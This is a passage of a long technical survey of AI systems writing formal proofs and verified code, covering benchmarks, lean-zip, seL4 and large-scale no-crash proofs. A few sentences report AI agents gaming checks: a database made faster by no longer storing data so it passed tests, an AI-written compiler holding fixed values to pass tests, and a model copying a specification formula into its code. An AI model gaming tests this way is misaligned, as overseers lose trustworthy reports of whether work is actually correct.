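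Because the existing benchmarks were nearly solved, the team built a harder one, AEGIS, in which AI wrote both the code and the specifications. One agent wrote Rust solutions to problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. A tool called Aeneas translated the solutions into Lean, and the team kept the 2,045 programs that passed their tests and gave the same outputs in both languages. Another agent then wrote 11,533 candidate specifications.

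EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements (52.7%), with 30 minutes for each. It did best on statements about edge cases (84.1%) and worst on what the team calls explicit contracts (31.0%). The team had left out statements that were meant to be false and those that random testing refuted, but some of the unproved statements may still be false, so the highest possible score is unknown.

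These tasks are harder mainly because the code is subject to the limits of a real machine. An addition can produce a number too large for a machine word, and an array access can fall outside the array's bounds. The proof has to rule out each such failure.

One of the programs is a merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted stretches into longer ones. Its 66 lines of Rust became 328 lines of Lean with eight loops. The theorem stated only that the program returns a result, without failing or running forever, for any list of 1 to 50,000 numbers. It did not require the output to be sorted. The same theorem would be trivial for a sorting function defined in pure mathematics, but EasyProver could not prove it for this program in the time allowed. Part of the difficulty is that the program computes positions that may lie past the end of the list before cutting them back, so a proof has to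 show that even these discarded values fit in a machine word.

### Imperative code with WybeCoder

The AEGIS programs were finished before anyone tried to verify them. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) gave the model only a specification and had it develop the program, loop invariants and proof together. These programs are imperative, meaning they change variables and arrays step by step, as most software does.

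WybeCoder combines the two verification approaches described earlier. A framework inside Lean turns the program and its invariants into verification conditions, an automatic solver proves the easy ones, and the language model proves the rest as Lean theorems. If an agent finds that a condition can't be proved, it can request a change to the program or an invariant. Every invariant has a name, so after a change the system can match old proofs to the new conditions and keep those that still apply.

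One program adds up the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers. GPT-5 found the invariant

15 × acc = i(2i − 1)(2i + 1)(12i² − 7)

where acc is the total after i passes through the loop. After two passes, for example, acc is 1 + 81 = 82, and both sides equal 1,230. The invariant gives the required formula once the loop ends, but the model still had to write an 82-line Lean proof of an algebraic identity.

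In April 2026, WybeCoder with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1% of VERINA, using 16 parallel agents with up to 32 turns each. This figure counts disproofs of impossible specifications as successes. The best result on a translated version of CLEVER was 62%. WybeCoder wrote and verified programs including a selection sort and a heapsort, but made only partial progress on a recursive quicksort. For three of the four models compared, a simple loop of attempts and error messages did better on VERINA than a more elaborate method that divided problems into subgoals, although the budgets were not identical.

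Gloeckle and colleagues leave out concurrent programs and programs that build data structures from pointers. Pointers are common in systems code, and according to *SL-VC*, a benchmark of 208 verification conditions from C programs that use them, standard solvers often fail on such conditions even with correct invariants.

### Proofs for existing systems software

The seL4 kernel allows a much larger test, because its engineers wrote tens of thousands of theorems with proofs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented at the systems conference OSDI in 2026, He, Li and colleagues trained small models on most of these theorems and tested whether they could prove about 2,800 others in Isabelle.

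Their system searches step by step, much as AlphaProof does. The model generates 128 possible next steps for a proof state, and Isabelle checks them. Simple rules repair some of the rejected steps, for instance by replacing a nonexistent lemma name with a similar one that exists. Other tools discard states that have counterexamples. If the search ends without a proof, Isabelle's automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the proof from the most promising states.

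With a 7-billion-parameter model, the system proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. Special training made a larger difference here than in Goedel-Code-Prover. On a sample of 200 theorems, the trained system proved 70.0%, while a version with the much larger DeepSeek v3.2, which had no training on seL4 but could look up similar proofs, proved 52.0%. seL4 has its own tactics and lemma library, which general-purpose models use badly. He and colleagues did not try a long agent loop with a leading model, which they list as future work.

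Most of the successes were short proofs. The proved theorems account for only 36.2% of the lines in the original proofs, and the success rate for proofs of more than ten lines was around 20%. The researchers calculate that their system would save 71.1% of expert effort, on average, based on how much of a human proof it could finish when given the beginning. This method treats every line as equal work and ignores the work of deciding which theorems to prove, including the invariants, which the system was given.

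*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, November 2026) shows what a general-purpose model can do on systems code without special training. It treats a Rocq proof as a file that a coding agent edits. The agent explains in words what went wrong, keeps the part of the proof that works and rewrites the rest.

The researchers tested ProofCoder on 280 lemmas that Frama-C had generated from annotated C code, 200 from a software verification competition and 80 from Linux kernel functions, such as those that copy memory and text. ProofCoder with GPT-6 Sol proved 60% of each group. AutoRocq, the previous leading system, proved about 47% with the same model at roughly twice the cost. ProofCoder cost an average of 8 cents per competition lemma and 18 cents per Linux lemma. When the researchers made it start again after every failure, it proved 81 of the competition lemmas instead of 120.

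A lemma about a loop shows why repair helps. The invariant covered array elements before position i, but the goal also included position i. ProofCoder applied the invariant directly, then used the failure to identify and add the missing case. AutoRocq also split the proof into the right cases, but got stuck because it did not match the remaining goal to an equivalent assumption written in another form.

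ProofCoder proved 60% of its lemmas, while EasyProver had resolved nearly all of NTP4VC, which contains similar conditions and also draws on Linux library functions. These results are weak evidence of which system is better, because NTP4VC's conditions came from verified code, whereas nobody has shown that all of ProofCoder's lemmas are provable. Earlier systems had proved only 88 of the 200 lemmas from the competition. Afonso and colleagues also stopped each attempt after 30 minutes or 200,000 tokens, not counting text that the model had already processed.

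### How the scores moved from 2025 to late 2026

Scores also rose quickly on vericoding, the task of writing both code and proof from a specification. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues reported a 27% success rate in Lean. Yao repeated the test on 423 of their Lean specifications in a May 2026 MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. Under the original procedure, newer commercial models did little better when they could not reason first. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% when given an agent loop, a search tool for Lean's library and up to 50 calls to the model.

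The other scores in this table are for proofs of supplied code, except those for CLEVER and AlgoVeri, which needed code from another source. The early figures for VERINA and NTP4VC come from published results collected by Ganguly and colleagues, and the early figure for CLEVER comes from Gloeckle and colleagues.

| Lean benchmark | Early score | Spring 2026 | October 2026, including refutations |
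|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 4.9% in one attempt, 2025 | 68.8% | 100% |
| CLEVER | Under 9%, 2025 | 54.0% | 79.0% of 143 tasks |
| AlgoVeri | 18.2%, best general-purpose model in early 2026 | 62.3% | 100% |
| NTP4VC | 3.0% in eight attempts, January 2026 | No result | 99.5% |
| Vericoding | 27%, 2025 | 95.0% of 423 tasks | No result |

Progress was less smooth than it appears in the table. Harmonic's prover Aristotle had already proved 160 of VERINA's 189 tasks in 2025 and refuted another 23. Goedel-Code-Prover's testing tool also found counterexamples for 23 tasks. If the benchmark still includes those tasks unchanged, a sound prover can prove at most 166 tasks, or 88%, and EasyProver's 100% must include at least 23 refutations. Goedel-Code-Prover proved about 78% of that maximum.

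A score that counts refutations along with proofs does not measure the share of programs proved correct, because a refutation can expose a fault but does not verify a program.

### Why scores in Dafny, Verus and Lean are not comparable

Bursuc and colleagues report 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, but their tasks differed between languages. AlgoVeri uses the same 77 algorithms with matching specifications in all three languages, and its results follow the same order. For Gemini 3 Flash, Li and colleagues cite 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

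In Dafny and Verus, the model writes annotations such as loop invariants, and a solver searches for the proof. In Verus, the model must also handle Rust's constraints, including fixed-size integers. In Lean, the model usually has to write the proof itself, so the same success rate means the model did more of the proving.

The ranking can also change with the amount of feedback. A failed solver call often shows little about what is missing, whereas Lean displays the exact goal left to prove. Goedel-Code-Prover relied heavily on this feedback and reached 62.3% on AlgoVeri in Lean, well above Gemini 3 Flash's score in Dafny, though it used far more computation.

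Even equal scores would not give equal assurance, because the tools differ in their trusted computing base. Lean frameworks such as WybeCoder's, which use a solver for part of the proof, make these differences even less clear. A fair comparison would need to use the same tasks and amount of computation, and include a list of what must be trusted in each tool.

### What can inflate the scores

If a problem or its solution was in a model's training data, the model's proof is still valid, but its score is weaker evidence of how it would do on new code. Ganguly and colleagues cannot rule this out for their competition problems, because Fable 5's training cutoff is not public. Li and colleagues compared the programs they trained on with the three benchmarks. They found no shared passage of 200 characters or more, and only two close matches among 427 tasks, neither of which would have allowed the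 model to reuse a proof. That check does not cover the underlying model's earlier training data.

seL4's proofs have long been public as well. He and colleagues found that their system's proofs resembled the originals less as they got longer, which is some evidence against memorization. The AEGIS specifications are new, although the programming problems behind them are not.

Most of the programs are also small. VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri consist of short exercises and individual algorithms. NTP4VC draws on larger projects but includes only selected conditions. Nine of them come from a 5,000-line parser for the certificates that identify websites, and verifying the parser would require proving all of its conditions. None of these benchmarks tests whether a prover can find invariants and lemmas that fit together across many functions, which verifying a whole system also requires.

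A specification can make a task too easy if it contains a formula that computes the answer, as some of VERINA's do. In one task, which was to count the numbers below a threshold, the model copied the counting expression from the specification into the program. The code was correct, but it matched the specification by definition, so the task tested almost nothing. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore required real imperative code and used another language model to enforce this. They point out that Harmonic's high VERINA score is hard to interpret without a similar check.

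Other specifications are too weak. One AEGIS program sorts the elements in even positions in ascending order and those in odd positions in descending order, but its theorem states only that the program succeeds and that the output is as long as the input. EasyProver's proof was substantial, adding 307 lines and showing that six loops run safely, yet a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the same theorem.

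The effect of such a weak specification depends on the task. If the code is fixed, as in AEGIS, the proof establishes something true but modest about a program that may still be good. In vericoding, the model also chooses the program, so a useless program can pass. This problem is more likely to affect Yao's 95.0% than EasyProver's results.

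## lean-zip: a compression library rewritten and proved by an AI agent

Most benchmark tasks are short and usually come with a specification. Early in 2026, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, set an AI agent the larger task of rewriting zlib, a widely used C compression library, in Lean and proving properties of the result. Lean's developers often cite the outcome, lean-zip, as a sign that AI can produce proved versions of practical software.

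### From C to Lean

The main account comes from Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. Morrison used Claude with no extra training in theorem proving and no special tools. The work had four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format and of DEFLATE, the compression method inside it.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
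3. Claude proved theorems about the Lean code.
4. Claude began a faster version, along with a proof that it gives the same results as the first. This step was unfinished in February.

Claude therefore wrote both the code and the proofs. De Moura says that Claude had "minimal human guidance" and that Claude itself chose one condition of the main theorem, but he does not say who chose the properties to prove. He describes one agent, but a blogger who later tested the library counts ten. According to AI Engineer (2026), a summary of a conference talk, the conversion took about a week and the proof is 32,000 lines long.

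The proof of the CompCert compiler is about the same length, and that project took Leroy about three person-years. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, and a compiler is harder to verify than a compression library, but the difference in time is still large. In another 2026 project, on less familiar material, Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Claude to help verify a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts. Lean's developers said in a June talk that the work ran to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies.

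De Moura acknowledges that zlib was a favourable choice. It does one thing at a time and has a clear published description, which makes it simpler than a database or a distributed system.

### The main theorem

zlib saves space in two ways. It replaces repeated text with a reference to an earlier copy, so that in "banana banana" the second word becomes an instruction to go back seven characters and copy six. It then uses Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. Decompression has to undo both steps.

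The main theorem states that it does. In plain words: take any data smaller than one gibibyte, compress it at any level, decompress the result, and you get exactly the original data back. The formal version has these parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `data : ByteArray` | Any sequence of bytes, whether text, a picture or random noise |
| `level : UInt8` | Any compression level from 0 to 255, although the library's own benchmarks use only 0 to 9 |
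| `data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024` | The condition: the data has fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes |
| `decompressSingle (compress data level)` | Compress the data, then decompress the result |
| `= .ok data` | Decompression succeeds, without an error, and returns the same bytes |

The theorem covers most files that people compress, since they meet its size limit. The limit comes from the proof, not from zlib. Lean normally accepts a function only if it can establish that the function terminates. One way to guarantee this is to give the function "fuel", a number that falls with each step, and to stop the function if the fuel runs out. A proof then has to show that the fuel lasts long enough, and Claude chose a size limit that made this possible. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

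On 8 May, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, still presented the theorem with the one-gibibyte limit. In the version from the June talk, the caller instead gives the decompressor a maximum output size, and the theorem applies whenever the original data fits within it. The maximum also lets a program that opens files from strangers stop a small malicious file from expanding to an enormous size.

### What the theorem leaves out

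The theorem would hold even if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, because every round trip would still succeed. Like the first specification of the sorting function, it omits properties that users take for granted, in this case that the output of `compress` is usually smaller than the input and is in the zlib format.

A less obvious failure would be a mistake shared by the compressor and decompressor, such as writing the bits in the wrong order and reading them back in the same wrong order. The round trip would work, but no other program could open the files. lean-zip has further theorems about the DEFLATE and gzip formats, but the ones de Moura mentions are also about round trips and have the same gap. The project's proofs about Huffman coding and checksums can narrow this gap because they constrain individual steps. The other evidence is the test suite. De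 Moura writes that passing it confirmed that the Lean version behaves like the original, but tests can only confirm this for the inputs they contain.

The theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it does not restrict what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file. For example, the zlib format includes a checksum for detecting damage, and a decompressor that ignored it would still pass every round trip. Lean itself gives some protection, because even without a proof, ordinary Lean code cannot read past the end of an array unnoticed, as C code can.

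The theorem doesn't cover memory use either, even in the newer version with a maximum output size. That version guarantees success when the output fits within the maximum, but a decompressor that ignored the maximum would also satisfy it. In March 2026, Morrison's *lean-zip* repository (kim-em) carried a warning that decompression in small pieces had no built-in limit, so programs that handle untrusted data should track the total output size themselves.

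Users also have to check which code they are running. In March, the repository described the library as Lean bindings for zlib and Zstandard (a newer compression format), which let Lean programs call the original C libraries. The examples there use `Zlib.compress` and `Zlib.decompress`, while the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress` and `ZlibDecode.decompressSingle`. A program that follows the examples may not be using any of the proved code.

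Finally, the theorem is about Lean functions as mathematical objects. To run them, Lean translates them into C, a C compiler turns the C into machine code, and Lean's runtime, written partly in C++, manages memory and reads files. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) names the compiler and runtime as possible sources of bugs even in a proved program.

### Two faults found by fuzzing

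In April 2026, a blogger had another Claude agent fuzz lean-zip, which means running it on huge numbers of distorted inputs. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes the experiment. The blogger first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the C library, so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect invalid memory access, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. In about 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

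The more serious one was in Lean's runtime. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, the extra 24 being for bookkeeping. A 64-bit computer's whole numbers wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴. If a program asked for the largest possible array, the sum was therefore

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23.

The runtime reserved 23 bytes, and the program could then read a whole file into that space and overwrite the memory beyond it. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time, and a fix was pending when the blogger wrote.

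It did not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the runtime works, but it could make the theorem useless in practice. Once an attacker has overwritten a program's memory, the machine may no longer be running the functions the theorem describes.

The other fault was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives. Each entry in an archive records its compressed size, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the recorded size against the size of the file. A tiny archive with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The usual `unzip` program checks this first. This fault did not contradict the theorem either, since no theorems covered the archive code.

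Both attacks worked because the archive code passed a number from an untrusted file to the runtime without checking it. Depending on the number, the program either crashed or overwrote its memory. A proof that the archive code never requests more bytes than the file contains would have blocked both attacks, even with the runtime fault still in place.

It is less clear how much the proofs contributed to the 105 million clean runs. The tools looked for crashes and memory errors, which the round-trip theorem does not cover, and could easily have missed incorrect output. The attacking agent, which did not know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system for the result. A Lean program without proofs might have done nearly as well on the same test.

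The repository lists one more weakness that fuzzing did not reveal. When lean-zip unpacks an archive, it creates a folder and then writes files into it. Between the two steps, another user of the same computer could replace the folder with a link to another location, and the files would be written there instead. Morrison notes that fixing this requires operating system functions that Lean's standard library does not offer.

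### De Moura's case for proved software

De Moura uses lean-zip to support a general argument about software written by AI. Like Kleppmann, he expects AI to make proof both cheaper and more necessary. People stop reading code carefully when it is usually good, and review was never fully reliable. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL security library that exposed private data, went undetected through two years of review. Tests can't replace proof either. His example is a C compiler of 100,000 lines that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile a working Linux, but according to de Moura it also contains fixed values put there to make tests pass. Someone who wanted to plant a flaw could likewise study the tests and write one they would miss.

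The argument is strong where the specification is complete, but De Moura goes too far when he writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". A useless program can satisfy a weak theorem, as the do-nothing compressor does. He also argues that tests miss errors that come from a wrong assumption they share with the code, while a proof makes assumptions explicit. lean-zip partly supports this, since its formal statement revealed a size limit that everyday descriptions of a compression library omit. But the round-trip theorem would not reveal a misreading of the zlib format shared by the compressor and decompressor.

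De Moura expects the largest gains when people combine proved components, because testing components separately misses the faults between them. He reasons that if each part is proved against a shared specification, the whole is correct too. The attacks on lean-zip came through a boundary between components, the archive code and the runtime, neither of which had been proved. His reasoning still holds, but it gives little assurance about a project that has proved only its core.

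He also concludes that the proof platform, not the ability of AI, now holds back verified software. As Lean's creator, he has an interest in that conclusion. The benchmark results only partly support it, because general-purpose models now solve most of the existing tests but EasyProver still failed on the merge sort.

### Optimization with a proof as a guard

Proof can also make software faster. Programmers often avoid risky optimizations because a subtle mistake might go unnoticed for years. If a machine checks the theorem after every change, an AI agent can try almost any optimization without someone having to read each attempt.

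There are two ways to set this up. One is to prove the round-trip theorem again for each new version. The other, which de Moura recommends more generally, is to keep a simple and slow program as the specification and prove that

fast(x) = simple(x) for every input x.

Everything proved about the simple program's results then holds for the fast one. For a compressor, requiring equality fixes every byte of the output, so the fast program cannot compress the data any better than the simple one. Requiring only the round-trip theorem allows better compression, but it also lets an agent gain speed by compressing less. DEFLATE permits blocks of uncompressed data, so an agent could stop compressing and still produce valid output. A benchmark for such an agent therefore has to measure file size as well as time.

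Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that AI agents made most of a long series of changes to lean-zip, and Lean rechecked the proof after each one. In a July 2026 benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, about 21% less than the 5.77 seconds taken by an implementation in Rust, a language known for speed. Other highly optimized libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

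Lorica contrasts this with a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed its tests, but it could not have satisfied a theorem that whatever a program writes can later be read back.

The proof does not ensure that a change to the program is an improvement. Adam Langley, who wrote a Zstandard decompressor after seeing lean-zip, explains one reason in *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026). Lean can alter an array in place only if no other part of the program still refers to it; otherwise it copies the whole array. A small edit that keeps an extra reference can therefore make a program drastically slower without changing its results, so every theorem still holds. Langley's own decompressor was ten times slower than the standard tool.

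Langley's experiment also gives an idea of how much time and money a more detailed theorem takes. Zstandard decodes data with a table of states, each of which gives a symbol and the number of bits to read before moving to the next state. AI models proved four facts about the function that builds this table, including that the table always has the right size and that no step can lead outside it. The proofs took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models first had to rewrite the function, because Langley's step-by-step style was hard to reason about. Unlike a round-trip theorem, these facts concern the format's inner workings. Langley also checked the function against three sample tables from the published standard.

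Langley then tried pairing optimized machine-level code with a proof that it matches a Lean function, but this worked only for tiny functions. Four months later, Verified Garbage (2026) announced a cryptography library built on the same idea, in which language models wrote assembly code for six processor families and proved that it matches specifications in Lean. Its developers can optimize that code as aggressively as they like. For the cryptographic routines themselves, users now mainly have to trust the library's formal model of each processor instead of Lean's compiler.

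## No-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Morrison's project replaced a C library with new code in Lean, but most of the C code in use will never get such a rewrite. In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem reported that Claude had proved a modest property of existing code on a large scale: 239 small test programs, built on 123 open-source libraries, cannot crash under stated conditions. The researchers wanted proofs because they think the standard defences are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

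### From a fuzz test to a theorem

To fuzz a library, a programmer first writes an entry point, a short function that takes a string of bytes and hands it to the library. For a library that opens pictures, it might look like this:

```
int test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  image *im = decode(data, size);
  if (im == NULL) return 0;     // not a valid picture
  assert(im->width > 0);
  free_image(im);
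  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes. Most fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach something new, and alter those further. The tester doesn't have to specify the correct picture. A run fails if the program crashes, a checking tool detects a bad memory access, or an assertion fails. An assertion, such as the one above about the picture's width, is a condition in the code that stops the program when it is false.

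Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs tests like this continuously for open-source projects, but even a fast fuzzer tries only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and trying them all at a million runs per second would take 38 billion years.

The theorem keeps the fuzz test's idea of failure and extends it to every input up to a size limit:

∀d, size(d) < 64 MB → run(B, d) exits normally

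Here B is the compiled test program, d is the input, and "run" is a mathematical model of the computer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. An endless loop would also violate the property, because the program would never exit.

The specifications were converted automatically from the existing fuzz tests, according to the Russian-language news site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Getting specifications this way takes little work because programmers had already chosen the entry points and assertions for their own purposes.

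A fuzz test can make a poor theorem, though. If the example above returned immediately for every input, it would never crash, and the proof would be easy but worthless. Less obviously, a test might leave an optional feature switched off, and then the theorem doesn't cover that feature.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

The proofs are about the instructions that a compiler produces for RISC-V, an open processor design. A proof about C source code would need a formal model of C, which is complicated and leaves the effect of some operations undefined. Users would also have to trust the compiler. Working with the compiled program avoids both problems, and the approach applies to any language that compiles to RISC-V. According to OpenNET, the main advantage is that nobody has to rewrite existing code in a language designed for verification.

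Here is a loop that adds up the bytes of an array, in simplified RISC-V code. a0 to a3 are registers, the processor's small storage slots. Register a0 holds the current address, a1 the address just past the end of the array, and a3 the total.

```
loop: beq  a0, a1, done   # stop if the end is reached
      lbu  a2, 0(a0)      # read the byte at address a0
      add  a3, a3, a2     # add it to the total
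      addi a0, a0, 1      # move to the next address
      j    loop
done:
```

A proof that this loop is safe needs an invariant much like the one for the sorting function: a0 is never below the start of the array and never above a1. If the first instruction doesn't end the loop, a0 is less than a1, so the next instruction reads a byte inside the array. The distance from a0 to a1 shrinks with every pass, so the loop ends.

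At this level, the invariant must also cover details that programmers rarely think about. The registers must still hold the values the surrounding code relies on, and nothing may have overwritten the program's instructions. Machine code has addresses but no arrays, so reading one byte past the end of an array is often a legal instruction that returns whatever is stored there. To rule out memory errors, the specification therefore has to define which accesses count as errors, and that definition is one of the things users must trust.

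RISC-V is a convenient choice because it is comparatively simple. Most PCs and servers use x86, which Leip (2026) describes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* as notably harder to model but much more widely used.

### 180 million lines of proof

OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives the project's total as a billion lines. The 180 million figure fits better with the size of the individual proofs, since it averages about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points.

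The seL4 proof has 23 lines for each line of C. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are probably much longer relative to the source code, although they establish far less. One reason is that machine code has a separate instruction for each small step. Another is that each test program is a static binary, a single file that includes the standard library functions it uses, so the proof has to cover those functions too. seL4's engineers also had to write and maintain their proof by hand, so they had a strong reason to keep it short.

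Nobody will read these proofs, which total 180 million lines and would take 17 years to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. Leaving them unread is acceptable as long as the proof kernel is sound, because a reader only needs to check the statement and the model of the computer. But no human reader would notice if Claude had exploited a fault in the checker.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes, while verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years. The figures are hard to compare because seL4's proof established a much stronger property of one carefully designed program, and "a few weeks" leaves out how many people and how much computing were involved. Still, a team working by hand could not have produced proofs for 123 unrelated libraries in a similar time.

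### Bugs that the proofs exposed

If a program can crash, any attempt to prove that it can't will fail, and the step that fails often points to the bug. Suppose a function copies a name into a 64-byte buffer, whose positions are numbered from 0 to 63. It first checks that the name has at most 64 characters, and after copying the name it adds a zero byte to mark the end. The proof has to show that the zero byte goes inside the buffer, but for a name of exactly 64 characters that means showing that 64 < 64. From this impossible goal, a developer can see that a 64-character name causes the overflow.

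A fuzzer would probably find that bug, because short names are easy to generate. It is less likely to find a bug triggered by a rare combination of values deep inside a valid file. A proof has to cover that combination even if no one has ever produced such a file.

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors, and prepared fixes for them. One bug, now listed as CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic says that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. These libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, so they had received more automated testing than most software.

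At first, the bug fixes may be more useful to the libraries' users than the proofs. A fix to libexpat's source code helps on every type of processor, while the proof applies only to one compiled version.

When Claude had to change a library before it could prove anything, the theorem applies to the changed library, and older copies remain vulnerable. The no-crash property is also a weak check on a fix, because the easiest way to stop a program from crashing on a complicated file is to refuse to open it. A careless patch could reject thousands of valid pictures and the theorem would still hold, so the library's maintainers and its ordinary tests have to catch that kind of damage.

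### The conditions of the guarantee

Each theorem holds inside a model, and people rarely use the libraries in exactly that way.

| In the theorem | In ordinary use |
|---|---|
| A RISC-V processor | Usually x86 or Arm |
| One static binary | Often a shared library, loaded when the program starts |
| A single thread | Often several threads that share memory |
| A model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | A real operating system, with varying memory |
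| The functions and options in the fuzz test | Whatever an application calls |
| Input under 64 MB | Any size |

A correct no-crash proof for a program compiled for RISC-V may not hold when the same source code is compiled for x86. Compilers normally treat C's `char` type, which holds a single character, as a number from 0 to 255 on RISC-V but from −128 to 127 on x86. Suppose a library uses a `char` as an index into a 256-entry table. On RISC-V every lookup is safe, but on x86 the byte 200 becomes −56, and the program reads memory before the start of the table.

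Other projects have since produced proofs about code for more common processors. Later the same month, Leip announced a proof by the security companies Zellic and V12 for one complete x86 program under Linux. Human experts guided the AI models. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reported proofs about the Signal messenger's library as compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design.

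Threads are a harder problem than a change of processor. If two threads share memory, one can change a value after the other has checked it but before the other uses it. A proof would have to cover every way their instructions could interleave. OpenNET lists threads among the remaining risks, along with dynamic linking (loading shared libraries at start-up) and hardware faults.

The test programs also request memory and files from the operating system, and the theorems assume that Linux behaves as the model describes. Removing that assumption would require a proof about the operating system. Another group has now completed such a proof for xv6, a much smaller kernel than Linux.

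Outsiders can check only part of the work. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications that Claude could not prove, and the trusted components that were not yet public. EconoTimes does not list the proofs for repaired libraries. Publishing the unproved specifications makes clear that 239 is the number of successes, not the number of attempts. It also gives other provers a set of hard problems from real software.

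### The Linux kernel's zlib code

The same project included two proofs that a program does the right thing, a much stronger claim than that it doesn't crash.

| | Fuzz-test programs | Linux kernel's zlib | Python interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code | People | People | Claude |
| Basis of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | The published zlib format | The behaviour of standard Python |
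| What the proof establishes | No crash | The code follows the format | The interpreter follows a formal description of part of Python |

The Linux kernel contains its own copy of zlib, the compression library that lean-zip replaced. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that this copy conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format.

RFC 1950 describes what surrounds the compressed data. A file starts with two bytes of settings which, read together as one number, must be a multiple of 31. For example, the common pair 120 and 156 gives 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876 = 31 × 996. The file ends with a checksum of the original data. A decompressor must check these values and report an error if any is wrong. For the format of the compressed data itself, RFC 1950 refers to a separate description of DEFLATE.

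A theorem based on this document can therefore catch mistakes that lean-zip's round-trip theorem allows, such as a decompressor that ignores the checksum. The document is a fixed reference outside the program for the proof to use, and thousands of other programs also follow it.

Somebody still has to translate the English document into a formal specification, and a misreading would carry over into the theorem. The format also doesn't require good compression.

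### A Python interpreter written by Claude

In the third part of the project, Claude also wrote the program being verified, an interpreter in Rust that runs a subset of Python. The proof, done with the automated verifier Verus, shows that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves.

Python has no official formal description. Its reference manual is in English, and programmers treat CPython, the standard implementation, as the authority. The researchers' formal description is therefore a set of educated guesses about CPython, and a proof can't show whether those guesses are right. To check them, the researchers compared the new interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the disagreements were known edge cases.

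That leaves up to about 850 programs with different results. Because the interpreter is proven to follow its specification, these differences should come from the specification or from something the proof assumes, such as the correctness of the Rust compiler, rather than from coding mistakes in the interpreter.

Division shows how testing and proof complement each other. In Python, −7 // 2 is −4 because Python rounds down, while Rust rounds towards zero and gives −3. If the specification used Rust's rule by mistake, the interpreter would follow it, the proof would succeed, and Python programs would get wrong answers. Running random programs on both the interpreter and CPython would quickly reveal the mistake, because such programs often divide negative numbers.

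Now suppose the specification is right, but the code fails for one pair of numbers. A signed 64-bit integer in Rust ranges from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1. Dividing −2⁶³ by −1 gives 2⁶³, which doesn't fit, although Python can handle it. Millions of random programs might never perform that division, but Verus would reject the code until it handled the case.

This combination suits machine-written code because an AI that misunderstands Python may put the same misunderstanding into both the program and the specification. Running both interpreters provides evidence that doesn't come from the AI. But this only works because CPython already exists. Most new programs have no trusted older version to compare with, so their specifications have to come from somewhere else.

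The test also covers only the features that the random programs use, and only the subset of Python that the interpreter supports. A program outside the subset doesn't run at all, which is safer than giving a wrong answer but makes the interpreter less useful. The proof is also weaker than the no-crash proofs because it applies to Rust source code, so the compiler, Verus and its solver all have to be right.

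### Wrong answers without a crash

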